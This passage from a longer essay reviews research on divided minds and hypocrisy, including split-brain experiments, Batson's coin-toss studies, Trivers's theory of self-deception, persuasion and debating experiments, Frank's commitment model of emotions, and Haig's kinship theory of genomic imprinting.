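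The experiment's unusual strength is that the researchers knew the real reason for the left hand's choice, whereas Batson had to infer what each student knew from what she did and said. But surgeons had cut the connection that normally carries this information, so the experiment shows what a speaking system does when it lacks the facts, not how often it lacks them in an intact brain. The shovel and the chicken were also both sensible answers to the same request, so the experiment shows specialization and poor communication between the hemispheres, without any conflict of interests.

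Gazzaniga and the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who began the research on these patients, took such results as a sign that each hemisphere is separately aware. Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged this in 2017 with tests of two patients. The patients could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, about equally well in speech or with either hand. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that these patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness.

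Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that two separately aware hemispheres could pass the same tests. Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and one can pick up cues from movements the other causes, such as a shift of the eyes. A 2020 review by researchers from both sides, including Pinto and Volz, left the question open.

The press-secretary idea doesn't depend on whether the patient with the shovel had one consciousness or two. Either way, the content of the snow scene did not reach his explanation. The dispute does matter for counting selves, because a person may have two streams of perception and still be one subject, or may have two streams of awareness that cooperate so closely that nobody notices.

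Mather and Hurst look for something similar in people with intact brains. In a 1974 study, men who had just crossed a frightening bridge seemed to mistake the effects of fear for attraction to the woman interviewing them. Mather and Hurst suggest that a reproductive module had taken control and kept the danger-detecting module out of awareness. But a single reasoner who notices a pounding heart and an attractive woman could make the same mistake, so the study doesn't favour separate modules over a single reasoner.

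### What counts as a module

One objection to explanations like the one for the bridge is that a theorist can always name another module, just as one can always add another self to explain a diner's orders. Woodward and Cowie, critics of evolutionary psychology, accept that its practitioners sometimes offer behavioural evidence for a proposed module, but find that evidence rarely compelling. They add that evidence from neurobiology, genetics and the study of development is often missing.

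Fodor makes the complaint in his *London Review of Books* review, using one of Kurzban's examples. People like coffee, but not while they are drinking tea, and they like wine, but not at breakfast. A mind that consulted a list of its preferences would need many entries, so Kurzban proposes modules that the context can turn on and off. Fodor replies that every entry on the list would now need its own module, so the theory is no simpler.

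Fodor himself had popularized a narrower idea of a module in the 1980s. His modules work largely without access to a person's beliefs or to one another. The Müller-Lyer illusion suggests that parts of vision work this way, but Fodor never thought that reasoning did. Barrett and Kurzban reply in *Modularity in cognition* that critics keep attacking this notion when evolutionary psychologists mean something broader. In their sense, a module is a mechanism with a specialized function, and how much information it shares depends on that function.

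The reply makes it much easier to believe that the mind consists of modules, but it weakens the explanation of hypocrisy. Two mechanisms can have different functions and still share all their information. To explain how students can cheat and still feel that they acted fairly, Kurzban must also claim that particular information doesn't pass between modules. Specialization alone doesn't imply this, so he would have to establish it case by case.

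Fodor's deeper objection is about inference. Someone who believes P and believes Q will usually also believe "P and Q". If the two beliefs belong to separate modules, something must bring them together, and Fodor thinks an executive does this, which he identifies with the self. People do draw such conclusions reliably when a lot is at stake, and Kurzban's theory has to allow for it. But the objection requires only some process that can combine information from many sources, which needn't run all the time or control everything a person does. The student who cheats believes that the coin should decide and that the coin chose the other participant. She seems able to draw the conclusion, since students in front of a mirror mostly acted on it. Without the mirror, something kept the two beliefs apart or stopped them from affecting what she did.

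### Accident or design

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Accidental Hypocrite*, objects that Kurzban makes hypocrisy look like a by-product. Kurzban reasons that if separate modules cause speech and action, the mind's design "guarantees hypocrisy", since nobody should expect the two to match perfectly. Hanson thinks the mismatches are too convenient to be a by-product. He argues that people unconsciously track when others would notice a violation and when they could get away with it, and even coordinate with their associates to create circumstances that make violations easier. He thinks a large part of the mind evolved to coordinate this.

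Kurzban and Hanson partly agree, since Kurzban accepts that some modules produce useful propaganda. Hanson acknowledges this but thinks that a few such modules could not account for hypocrisy. Their views still lead to different predictions. If hypocrisy mostly results from poor communication between modules, people should break their own rules to their disadvantage about as often as to their advantage. A student whose modules communicated poorly would sometimes win the toss and take the dull task anyway. In Batson's experiments, however, the errors heavily favoured the students. The participants who accepted a coin only when they could fudge the result also support Hanson, since their principles and their interests were evidently well coordinated.

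Hanson's account fits less well with the privacy of Batson's experiment. The other participant would never learn about the choice, so a mind adapted to avoid blame had little reason to bother with a coin. Hanson could answer that ancestral groups offered little privacy, or that the students suspected the experimenters were watching, which was true in at least one study. The first answer is hard to test, but researchers could test the second by giving students convincing proof that nobody could ever find out what they did.

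Hanson also disagrees with Kurzban about how selection would shape the parts of the mind. He thinks evolution could have matched people's norms and actions closely if that had been advantageous, so the remaining gap is probably useful. His argument assumes that selection had enough time and suitable variation to close the gap. If he is right, pressure to coordinate the parts of a mind needn't make people follow the norms they state, and people with highly unified minds could be better at hypocrisy than people with divided ones.

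### One reasoner who wants to feel honest

A student who wants the better task and also wants to think well of herself might cheat on a coin toss without any division in her mind. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people behave this way, cheating for gain but only as far as they can without having to see themselves as dishonest.

Suppose a student values the better task 10 units more than the dull one but loses 7 units of self-respect if she takes it outright, for a net gain of 3. If she tosses a coin and obeys it, she gets the better task half the time, which is worth 5. If she tosses it and takes the better task regardless, she always gains the 10 units and loses self-respect only when the coin goes against her. If she loses 6 units each time that happens, this plan is worth 10 − 3, or 7, so she tosses the coin and cheats. If a mirror raises that loss to 12, cheating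 is worth 10 − 6, or 4, so she obeys the coin. In both cases she sticks to her plan once the coin has landed. One utility function therefore explains the toss, the cheating and the effect of the mirror.

Rai and Holyoak (2011), in *The Rational Hypocrite*, also explain hypocrisy with a single reasoner, but without a concern for self-image. They suggest that an apparent hypocrite may honestly see less similarity between her action and the standard she endorsed than her critics do. In their first experiment, people judged an action less hypocritical when it was less similar to the earlier standard. A student could believe that people should generally have equal chances but think that a trivial choice in a laboratory is different. This explanation fits Sie's doubts about the students who took the better task outright, but it works less well for those who adopted the coin as their own procedure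 and ignored it a minute later.

The best-known experiment by Mazar and her colleagues failed to replicate. Students solved number puzzles for money, and some of them could exaggerate their scores without being caught. Those who had first tried to recall ten books exaggerated, but those who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication by 25 laboratories, with several thousand students, and found no such effect. The failure concerns the moral reminder, so people may still cheat within limits that protect their self-image. But Batson's mirror is supposed to work in a similar way, by drawing attention to a person's standards, and it has been tested only on small samples.

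Other evidence fits both theories. In *Limited capacity to lie* (van 't Veer, Stel and van Beest, 2014), 173 people rolled a die in private and reported the results, one of which determined their pay. The researchers expected people to be more honest under mental load, because justifying a lie takes effort, and they concluded that load interferes with dishonesty. A single reasoner might need that effort to protect her self-image, while Kurzban's press secretary might need it to prepare an explanation.

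The self-image theory also has a gap, because it assumes that the student loses 6 units of self-respect for cheating and 7 for honest selfishness. This is odd, since the student who ignores the coin takes the same task as the one who never tosses it and also pretends to be fair. Batson's students did rate themselves in this order. The theory can include the difference as a fact about what people feel, but explaining it requires the student to give herself credit for the toss while paying little attention to what she did next. A single reasoner might do this through inattention, and a divided mind might do it by keeping the information in different places. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to find out, as Gazzaniga and LeDoux could with the snow scene, whether the system that produced the self-rating had access to information about how the coin landed.

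## Persuaders who believe their own case

Batson's students divided the tasks in private, so a flattering view of what they had done could not gain them anything from other people. But a job applicant who overrates her ability may convince an employer to overrate it too. Several theorists have argued that this kind of advantage explains why a mind would hide facts from itself or put some of its motives beyond its own control.

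The proposed advantages of self-deception, commitment and deniability differ. With self-deception, someone who believes a falsehood may tell it more convincingly. With commitment, someone whose anger would make her carry out a threat, even if it harmed her, may never have to do so. With deniability, others can't easily blame someone for acting against a fact she has avoided learning.

### Trivers's hypothesis

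In Scientific American's *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers recalls asking why selection would produce wonderful organs of perception and then distort the information on its way to the conscious mind. He first published his answer in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals gain by deceiving each other, they also gain by detecting deceit. A liar who knows she is lying may give herself away, and she avoids that risk if she believes the falsehood. According to the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, Trivers imagined a mind that stores both versions, with the truth mostly in the unconscious part and the falsehood in the conscious part, which is the part other people encounter.

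Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added that self-deception spares a speaker the mental effort of lying, and that people tend to punish a sincere mistake less than a lie. Self-deceivers can also show more confidence than they have earned. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the psychologist Cameron Anderson found in 2012 that others see overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status.

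Philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains. Much like Kurzban, von Hippel and Trivers avoid the resulting paradox by dividing the mind, in their case into conscious and unconscious memories and attitudes. But they also count biased searching as self-deception, and this doesn't require the person to know the truth unconsciously. An applicant who reads only her good reviews never finds out what is in the bad ones. In this broad sense, self-deception means acquiring or keeping a favourable false belief by handling evidence in a biased way, without consciously lying to oneself.

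Some commentators wanted to define self-deception more narrowly. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, applied the term to people who keep themselves uninformed about something unwelcome, and called the slanted handling of information "self-bias". Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, required two representations, one accurate and one inaccurate, with the part of the mind that holds the accurate one controlling what reaches the other part. He thought Trivers had explained why this odd arrangement might evolve, but only where there is an audience to fool.

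Pinker objects to extending the theory to people who are supposedly overoptimistic in order to motivate themselves. Suppose a venture has a 35 per cent chance of success and is worth trying, but a person acts only when she thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. Evolution could make her believe the chance is 70 per cent, or it could lower her threshold to 30 per cent. Lowering the threshold is better, because other decisions may depend on the same belief. A man who always dresses too warmly could alter his thermometer to read five degrees high, but he would then leave his plants outside on a freezing night.

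In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec proposed that the speaker is her own audience. People learn what they are like partly from what they say and do, so they have a reason to produce flattering evidence even when alone. Ainslie's drinker similarly treats tonight's choice as evidence. This would explain why some self-deceivers repeat an affirmation like a ritual without seeming to believe it. In *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers considered ten questions from the commentaries, including whether two representations are necessary, and concluded that none required a major change to their theory.

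### An interview about an intelligence test

If Trivers is right, people should become more confident when they have someone to persuade. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this with 288 people in Munich (*Deception and Self-Deception*, 2019). Each took a short intelligence test and belonged to an anonymous group of four. After the test, half of them, the "contestants", learned that they would be interviewed by other participants playing employers, and could earn €15 by convincing them that they had scored in the top two of their group. The rest did not yet know about the interviews. Because the news came after the test, it could not have changed how hard anyone worked on it.

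Everyone then estimated their chance of being in the top two. The contestants' average was 62.0 per cent and the control group's 57.8. An accurate average would have been 50, because two of every four people are in the top two. Both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of an interview increased the excess by about half. Participants could win €3 for accuracy and knew that no other participant would see their answers, so the difference was probably not just boasting.

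The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and would not be significant without one unusually modest member of the control group. A second experiment with 400 people gave stronger evidence, with averages of 60.8 and 54.4 per cent (p = 0.006).

To find out whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave each contestant a hint that was wrong a quarter of the time. A computer drew a ball from an urn of twenty, of which fifteen were black if the contestant had really finished in the top two and five were black if not, so a black ball was good news. Each contestant then faced four employers in turn and spoke one sentence, stating the percentage chance that he or she was in the top two. Among contestants with the same true result, employers rated those who had seen a black ball 5.65 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that each extra point of private confidence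 added 0.32 points to the employer's rating, roughly half through the stated number and half through the contestant's manner.

Combined, these effects are small. The contestants' extra 4.2 points of confidence would have raised an employer's rating by about 1.3 points. A false belief also cost little under the payment scheme. A person who overestimated her chances by 12 points lost about 2 cents on average, while a successful interview was worth €15. The experiment also doesn't establish that contestants who had inflated their own confidence persuaded anyone, because the ball changed people's confidence from outside.

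In a third of the sessions, employers first read a three-minute tutorial on detecting lies. Their ratings then followed the contestants' true results rather than their confidence. The researchers draw no conclusion from this, because very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, so they could hardly separate confidence from ability. If the result held up, it would be a problem for Trivers's theory, which predicts that self-deceivers do especially well against skilled observers.

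Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people grew more confident when they expected to persuade others, and that confidence made them more persuasive. Participants could look for information about their own performance, and those with someone to persuade searched in ways more likely to bring good news. Such selective searching is a fairly ordinary way that people could become overconfident.

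### Debaters who don't choose their side

In competitive debating, chance decides what a person has to defend, whereas an applicant may have many reasons to think well of herself. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round the organizers announced a motion, for example that tech companies owning both platforms and products should be broken up, and randomly assigned teams to propose or oppose it. The teams had fifteen minutes to prepare.

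Just before the speeches, debaters estimated how likely it was that factual claims helpful to one side or the other were true. They also estimated the chance that proposing teams would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case separately from confidence in their own skill. Both questions carried a prize for accuracy.

Before sides were assigned, the future proposers and opposers held the same beliefs about the facts. After fifteen minutes of preparation, proposers gave claims favouring their side 7.2 percentage points more credence than opposers did, and were 5.9 points more confident in the proposing teams. The two groups barely differed in how they chose between charities connected with the motion. After an hour of debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points and the gap in confidence was 7.9, even though debaters could now name more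 of the other side's arguments. At the two online tournaments, most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce either gap. The tournament's adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions without a side to defend, did somewhat better. The comparison implies that bias cost a debater about €2 in expected winnings when the prize was €50. Experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs only about half as much as the others, but their confidence in their assigned side rose just as much. The adjudicators predicted the size of that rise almost exactly, so the debating community evidently knows about the bias but still has it.

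Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory studies and found effects about a fifth as large on average. Soldà's participants argued their case in writing and showed about a third of the effect found in Munich, where contestants met employers face to face. Trivers would expect such a difference, since readers can't see a writer blush, but the two studies also differed in many other ways.

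Conviction may not have helped the debaters much. Those whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side received slightly better scores, but the difference could be due to chance (p just under 0.10). A simpler explanation of the bias is that people spend fifteen minutes collecting arguments for one side and then forget to allow for how one-sided their search was. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounts for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their data whether the bias is an adaptation for persuading people or a by-product of preparing to do so.

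### Anger that a thief can foresee

A bargainer can commit himself without believing anything false. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can strengthen his position by having no choice. In one example, a man threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets ten dollars, and he is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling's bargainer restricts himself to change what someone else does, unlike a drinker who precommits to restrict his own later self.

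In the late 1980s two other economists, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, suggested that emotions provide this kind of commitment. Anger guarantees threats and guilt guarantees promises. Frank imagined a man called Jones with a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Jones could take Smith to court and recover the briefcase, but the day would cost him $300 in earnings. If a conviction is as bad for Smith as losing $1,000, the outcomes are:

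| | Smith | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Smith doesn't steal | 0 | 0 |
| Smith steals, Jones lets it go | +200 | −200 |
| Smith steals, Jones goes to court | −1,000 | −300 |

A Jones who cares only about money won't go to court over a stolen briefcase, and a Smith who knows this will steal it. If Smith knows that Jones would be furious enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone. The angry Jones is $200 better off than the calculating one, and he never has to act on his anger.

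An angry person loses this advantage if thieves can't recognize him. Suppose a share p of the people Smith might rob are angry types. Stealing then brings Smith 200(1 − p) − 1,000p dollars on average, which is positive when p is below one sixth. Above one sixth, the threat protects everybody, including calculating people who would never carry it out. If a few reckless thieves steal regardless, each theft costs an angry victim $100 more than a calculating one, so angry types slowly become less common. Once their share falls below one sixth, thieves rob everyone and the angry types do even worse.

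A visible sign changes this. If angry people flush easily and others don't, thieves will rob only those who don't, which makes flushing valuable and worth faking. If faking is effortless, mimics get the same protection and save $100 whenever a reckless thief strikes, so they gradually replace the people they imitate. Thieves eventually learn to ignore flushing.

Suppose instead that keeping up the act costs $50 per encounter, and that a share e of encounters are with reckless thieves. A mimic loses 50 + 200e on average and a genuinely angry person loses 300e, provided that at least one flusher in six is genuine. The genuine type does better as long as e is below one half. If the act costs only $5, the genuine type does better only if reckless thieves make up less than one encounter in twenty. A signal can therefore be trustworthy even if it can be faked, as long as faking it costs more than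 the mimic saves.

Frank thought that faces provide such signals because some of their muscles are hard to move at will. He also expected honest types and mimics to coexist, because people stop bothering to check for mimics when mimics are rare. In an experiment, he and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that strangers who had talked for half an hour could predict who would betray a partner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma better than chance, though far from perfectly.

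Guilt works the same way for promises. An investor can give £100 to a partner who would turn it into £300. She will refuse if she expects him to keep it all. If she can tell that he would feel guilty enough to return half, she invests, and he ends up £150 richer than a partner who felt no guilt.

People do retaliate even when it leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. The second player often rejects offers below about a fifth of the total, even from a stranger they will never meet again, and most proposers offer considerably more than that. This fits Frank's argument but doesn't show that anger evolved for its strategic value.

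Deterrence also doesn't require two parties inside one person. A man with a single utility function that includes a strong taste for revenge would also go to court. His anger just has to prevail over his interest in the $300 when the moment comes. A division between anger and calculation would achieve this, and someone who regrets an outburst the next morning may well be divided in this way. But a Jones who regretted nothing would deter Smith equally well.

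### Choosing not to know

The economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang reported in 2007 that many people avoid learning whether their choice hurts someone. In the simplest version of their experiment, a participant could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split.

In another version, the participant again chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she couldn't see what either option gave the stranger. Half the time the payments were the same as before. The rest of the time the $6 option gave the stranger $5 and the $5 option gave only $1, so taking the larger sum helped them both. She could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Some 44 per cent did not click, and when the payments were the same as before, fewer than half of participants chose the equal split.

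Someone who simply wanted a fair outcome would have clicked. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people who act fairly do so because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, and that uncertainty gives them "moral wiggle room" to take the money.

The main finding has held up well. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues combined 22 papers with more than 6,500 participants. About 40 per cent avoided easily available information about the consequences of their choices, and people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could remain ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences. Those who chose to find out were also somewhat more generous than people who were told without asking, so part of the pattern arises because generous people are keener to know. Laziness also contributes, since Zachary Grossman found that far fewer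 people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively.

Ignorance also partly protects people from punishment by others. Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Weber let a third participant punish unfair choices, and those who had avoided the information were punished less than those who had knowingly produced the same result. But the third participants also punished people for avoiding the information, even when nobody was harmed.

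By Bandura's definition, the participant who doesn't click is a self-deceiver, but no hidden part of her has to know what the stranger will get. She knows that she doesn't know. A single chooser who values both money and a clear conscience would behave this way if her conscience reacted more strongly to harm she knows about than to harm she has decided not to investigate, which is strange but not inconsistent.

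### Hints

A speaker can also keep the facts deniable while knowing them perfectly well. In 2008 Pinker published a model of indirect speech with the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the psychologist James Lee. Their example is a driver who would like to bribe a police officer but can't tell whether the officer is honest. Suppose a ticket costs $100, the bribe costs $50, and an arrest for bribery costs the equivalent of $1,000. These are the driver's losses:

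| | Dishonest officer | Honest officer | Average if half are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Offers a bribe openly | 50 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Wonders aloud about settling it here | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Openly offering a bribe is better than staying silent only if about 95 per cent of officers are dishonest. Hinting is better than both, whatever the share of dishonest officers, as long as a dishonest officer understands the hint and an honest one can't prove what it meant. The advantage would shrink if honest officers could get drivers convicted for hinting, or if dishonest officers often missed the hint.

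People also hint when no law is involved, as when one friend invites another up for coffee after dinner. Pinker, Nowak and Lee suggest that a blunt proposal would make the speaker's wish common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If a hint is refused, both may be fairly sure what it meant, but each can still be unsure what the other understood, and the friendship can continue on its old terms.

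The driver does best as a single, well-informed strategist. If he had deceived himself into thinking he was only asking how to pay the fine, he might not notice when the officer accepted the bribe.

### Would one strategist do as well?

Ordinary motivated reasoning, in which a single biased belief guides both speech and action, explains the persuasion experiments better than a well-informed strategist does. A strategist would overstate his chances to employers but give his honest estimate in private, where accuracy was rewarded. The contestants and debaters changed their private estimates, which can be explained without assuming a second, more accurate belief. The researchers did not look for such a belief, and the larger prize did not reveal one.

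Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim made the classic attempt to find a case of self-deception in 1979. They played people recordings of voices, including their own. Listeners sometimes failed to identify their own voice, but their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, still rose as it usually did when they heard themselves. This seems to meet Pinker's requirement for two representations, though a skin response hardly counts as a belief. Douglas and Gibbins later found a similar pattern with the voices of acquaintances, which people have little reason to deny recognizing.

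The divided mind Trivers described should have a great advantage over a merely biased one, because the hidden truth could guide a person's actions while the falsehood guided her speech. Real persuaders don't seem to benefit this way. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who put their own savings into the same underperforming funds they sold for commission. In the years around the 2007–8 financial crisis, people who worked in mortgage sales did worse with their own property than colleagues in other departments. Someone acting on the hidden truth would have sold these investments without buying them. The advisers may have believed their own sales talk, although people who already liked such funds may also have been more willing to sell them.

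Self-deception may also harm people in their dealings with others. In the commentary *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey points out that people who are blind to their own deceit may become worse at noticing it in others. Listeners can also adapt. If employers learn that most applicants overrate themselves by ten points, they will subtract ten points from everyone. Applicants who rate themselves accurately will then be underrated, so the bias could persist even after it stops fooling anybody and gives overconfident applicants no advantage.

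## A child's maternal and paternal genes

A motive that Trivers would call hidden still serves the person who hides it, and hunger and thirst both help the same mouse to survive. Genes in one body can be divided more deeply, because different outcomes may most increase the transmission of different genes. Biologists call this intragenomic conflict. They often call the outcomes that help a gene spread its "interests", a usage that is unrelated to Ainslie's and doesn't imply that genes want anything.

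A child receives one copy of most genes from each parent, and normally both copies are active. In genomic imprinting, only the copy from a particular parent is active. A chemical mark added in the mother's ovary or the father's testes records which parent the gene came from. The mark stays in the child's body cells but is replaced in the child's own eggs or sperm. A gene that a man got from his mother therefore becomes a paternal gene in his daughter, and a maternal gene again in her children.

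Kotler and Haig (2018), in *The tempo of human childhood*, put the number of known imprinted human genes at more than 315, a small fraction of the total. The existence of imprinting needs an explanation, because a person with only one active copy of a gene has no backup if that copy is faulty.

### Three half-brothers

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would give his life for more than two drowning brothers or more than eight drowning cousins. A brother has a one in two chance of carrying a copy of any given gene of Haldane's, and a cousin a one in eight chance, so at those numbers the rescue saves more copies than it loses. In *Genomic Imprinting*, the evolutionary biologist David Haig (2002) asks instead whether Haldane should die for three half-brothers with the same mother but different fathers.

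| Gene in Haldane | Chance that each half-brother has a copy | Expected copies saved |
|---|---|---|
| From his mother | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| From his father | 0 | 0 |
| From either, with no mark of origin | 1/4 | 0.75 |

Haldane's death would destroy one copy of each gene. Selection on genes that act only when inherited from the mother would therefore favour the sacrifice, and selection on the others would oppose it.

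Haig's kinship theory of imprinting applies this reasoning to pregnancy. Suppose a foetus can take extra food that benefits it by 10 units but harms the mother's next child by X units, and that the next child will have a different father. A maternal gene does better if the foetus takes the food whenever X is below 20, because the next child has only half a chance of carrying a copy. For a gene with no mark of origin, the limit is 40. A paternal gene does better however large X is, provided that the mother stays healthy enough to raise the child. Selection should therefore favour paternal genes that make the foetus take more from the mother and maternal genes that make it take less.

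If the mother always has children with the same man, the next child is as likely to carry a copy of a paternal gene as of a maternal one, and the disagreement disappears. Paul Vrana, a researcher in biologist Shirley Tilghman's laboratory, studied this by crossing two species of mice. In the first, a female had about an 80 per cent chance of having her next litter with the same male. In the second, a single litter often had several fathers, so paternal genes should have evolved to extract more from the mother. As the theory predicts, the offspring were unusually large when the father came from the second species and unusually small when the mother did. The two species also differ in many ways besides mating habits, but according to Haig, Vrana traced most of the size difference to imprinted genes.

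### A growth gene and its brake

The best-understood example involves two mouse genes with opposite effects. *Igf2* is active when it comes from the father and makes a protein that promotes growth. *Igf2r* is active when it comes from the mother and makes a receptor that binds the growth protein and leads to its destruction.

Mice that inherit a broken copy of *Igf2* from their father weigh about 60 per cent of normal at birth, according to *Insulin-like growth factors in embryonic and fetal growth and skeletal development*. They are indistinguishable from mice with two broken copies, because the intact copy from their mother is silent. In *Postnatal Survival of Mice with Maternal Duplication of Distal Chromosome 7*, researchers switched on the maternal copy in mice with a broken paternal one, and the animals were close to normal weight at six weeks. The maternal copy can evidently do the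 same job, so it is silent because of the imprint and not because of a defect.

Losing the maternal copy of *Igf2r* has the opposite effect. Hughes, Frago and colleagues (2013), in *Maternal Transmission of a Humanised Igf2r Allele*, describe earlier experiments in which mice without this copy grew too large and died around birth. The receptor has other functions, but *Maternal transmission of an Igf2r domain 11* reports overgrowth and some deaths after a mutation at the site that binds the growth protein. This is good evidence that the receptor limits size by removing that protein.

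Two mechanisms can oppose each other without serving opposed interests, as an animal's separate sensors for heat and cold do. The stronger evidence for Haig's theory is that, as it predicts, the active copy of the growth gene in mice comes from the father, while the active copy of *Igf2r*, which restrains growth, comes from the mother. In primates both copies of *Igf2r* are active, so the mouse experiments do not apply exactly to humans.

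### Prader–Willi syndrome

About one baby in 20,000 is born with Prader–Willi syndrome, in which the paternal genes in one region of chromosome 15 are inactive or missing. *Face processing and exploration of social signals in Prader-Willi syndrome* attributes about 65 per cent of cases to a missing paternal copy of the region, 30 per cent to two maternal copies and no paternal one, and 5 per cent to a faulty imprint. Babies with the syndrome have weak muscles, suck feebly and sleep a lot. From about the age of three they gain too much weight, and they later develop an enormous appetite and rarely feel full. Babies who are instead missing the maternal genes in the same region have Angelman syndrome and wake excessively.

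Kotler and Haig explain the babies' behaviour by its effect on the mother's next pregnancy. Frequent breastfeeding suppresses her fertility, so a baby that wakes often and sucks hard delays the birth of a sibling who would compete for her care. Paternal genes gain more from the delay than maternal genes do, because the sibling may have a different father. On this theory, a new mother's exhaustion is partly an adaptation of genes that her baby got from its father. Babies without these genes should be undemanding, as babies with Prader–Willi syndrome are.

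The later appetite is harder to explain, because one might expect a child without paternal genes to keep demanding little. Haig at first linked the change to weaning, when solid food begins to replace milk, but he and Kotler now place it later. Other great apes nurse their young until they can feed themselves, but people in societies without modern contraception typically wean children at two or three and then give them specially prepared food until about seven. Children of five to seven in these societies produce about half of what they eat. A child who eagerly looks for food burdens its mother less, so Kotler and Haig interpret the extreme appetite as exaggerated foraging that paternal genes would normally delay.

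Children with Prader–Willi syndrome also tend to have an early rise in adrenal hormones, which Kotler and Haig associate with growing independence, as do children with Silver–Russell syndrome, another imprinting disorder in which some paternal genes are inactive. This fits the theory, but its explanation of appetite is still weaker than that of suckling. Haig revised the explanation of appetite to fit a pattern already known to doctors, and a theory that can attribute both too little and too much appetite to the same missing genes is hard to refute. Prader–Willi syndrome also disrupts the hypothalamus, so the overeating may simply result from damage and never have benefited any gene.

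### Matching mother and child

Jason Wolf and Reinmar Hager proposed an explanation of imprinting, called the coadaptation theory, that involves no conflict. Suppose a gene affects both how much milk a mouse provides and how much her pups demand, and pups do best when demand matches supply. A pup's maternal copy of the gene matches one of its mother's two copies, but its paternal copy may be a different version. Silencing the paternal copy therefore makes it more likely that demand will match supply, which helps both mother and pup.

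Both theories predict that imprinting should affect interactions between mothers and their young, so much of the evidence doesn't distinguish them. Researchers found imprinting in marsupials but not at the genes they examined in the platypus, which lays eggs, and imprinting evolved separately in some fish that nourish their embryos through a placenta. *Grb10*, a gene that restrains growth in mice and is active mainly in the copy inherited from the mother, could fit either theory. *Igf2* is better evidence for Haig's theory because the mother's copy is silent, whereas a benefit to offspring from matching their mother would be a reason to silence the father's copy.

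*Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish* counts thirteen hypotheses about why imprinting evolved, and calls the kinship theory the best supported. But the kinship theory may not explain every case. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* reports that many genes remain imprinted at stages of life when parental care should no longer matter. Another theory is that imprinting evolved because some genes help one sex and harm the other, so a son, for example, gains by using the version that succeeded in his father.

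### From growth to indecision

Several biologists have suggested that these conflicts extend to the adult mind. W. D. Hamilton, who developed the mathematics behind Haldane's joke, wrote in 1987 that people are not "consistent wholes", even in principle, and thought this might comfort anyone facing an agonizing decision. Trivers went further, claiming that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self" that are often in conflict. Haig notes that a difficult choice can take up a whole day, even when either option would be better than continued indecision. A computer that maximized fitness would just choose, so he suggests that different agents in the mind may be having a political argument, though he calls the idea very speculative.

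Suppose a woman's cousin, the daughter of her mother's sister, asks her for a loan. Through this relationship, the cousin has a one in four chance of carrying a copy of any given gene the woman inherited from her mother, and no chance of carrying a copy of one she inherited from her father. Selection on the two sets of genes could therefore favour different degrees of generosity. This alone does not show that the woman feels torn because one set urges her to lend and the other urges her to refuse.

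The philosopher David Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, argues that this step does not follow. Suppose paternal genes make a baby cry more and maternal genes make it cry less. The baby will still have a definite tendency to cry. That tendency may not be the one that would best serve its genome as a whole, but it need not be inconsistent. Similarly, the couple looking for a flat could disagree about light and rent and still choose consistently.

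Spurrett also doubts that genetic conflict would produce subagents. An imprinted gene can strengthen or weaken a preference, and perhaps add or remove one. Even if many genes do this, the result may still be a single system with different preferences and no internal conflict, even though genetic conflict shaped it.

Haig accepts a weaker possibility, in which imprinted genes change the balance between systems that already exist for other reasons. In experiments by the neuroscientist Barry Keverne and colleagues, some mouse embryos contained a mixture of normal cells and cells with only paternal or only maternal genes. The cells with only paternal genes contributed more to the hypothalamus and hardly at all to the cortex, while those with only maternal genes did roughly the reverse. Haig has speculated that this division might correspond to passion and reason. If the two sets of genes benefited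 from different behaviour, each could gain by enlarging one part of the brain, even though that part would have evolved for other reasons.

Nobody has shown that maternal and paternal genes in mice have opposing effects on what those brain areas do, let alone that people experience such a conflict as indecision. The evidence for effects on infant growth and suckling is much better. Prader–Willi syndrome also makes a single "paternal self" less plausible, because some of the missing paternal genes normally delay puberty and others promote sexual development.

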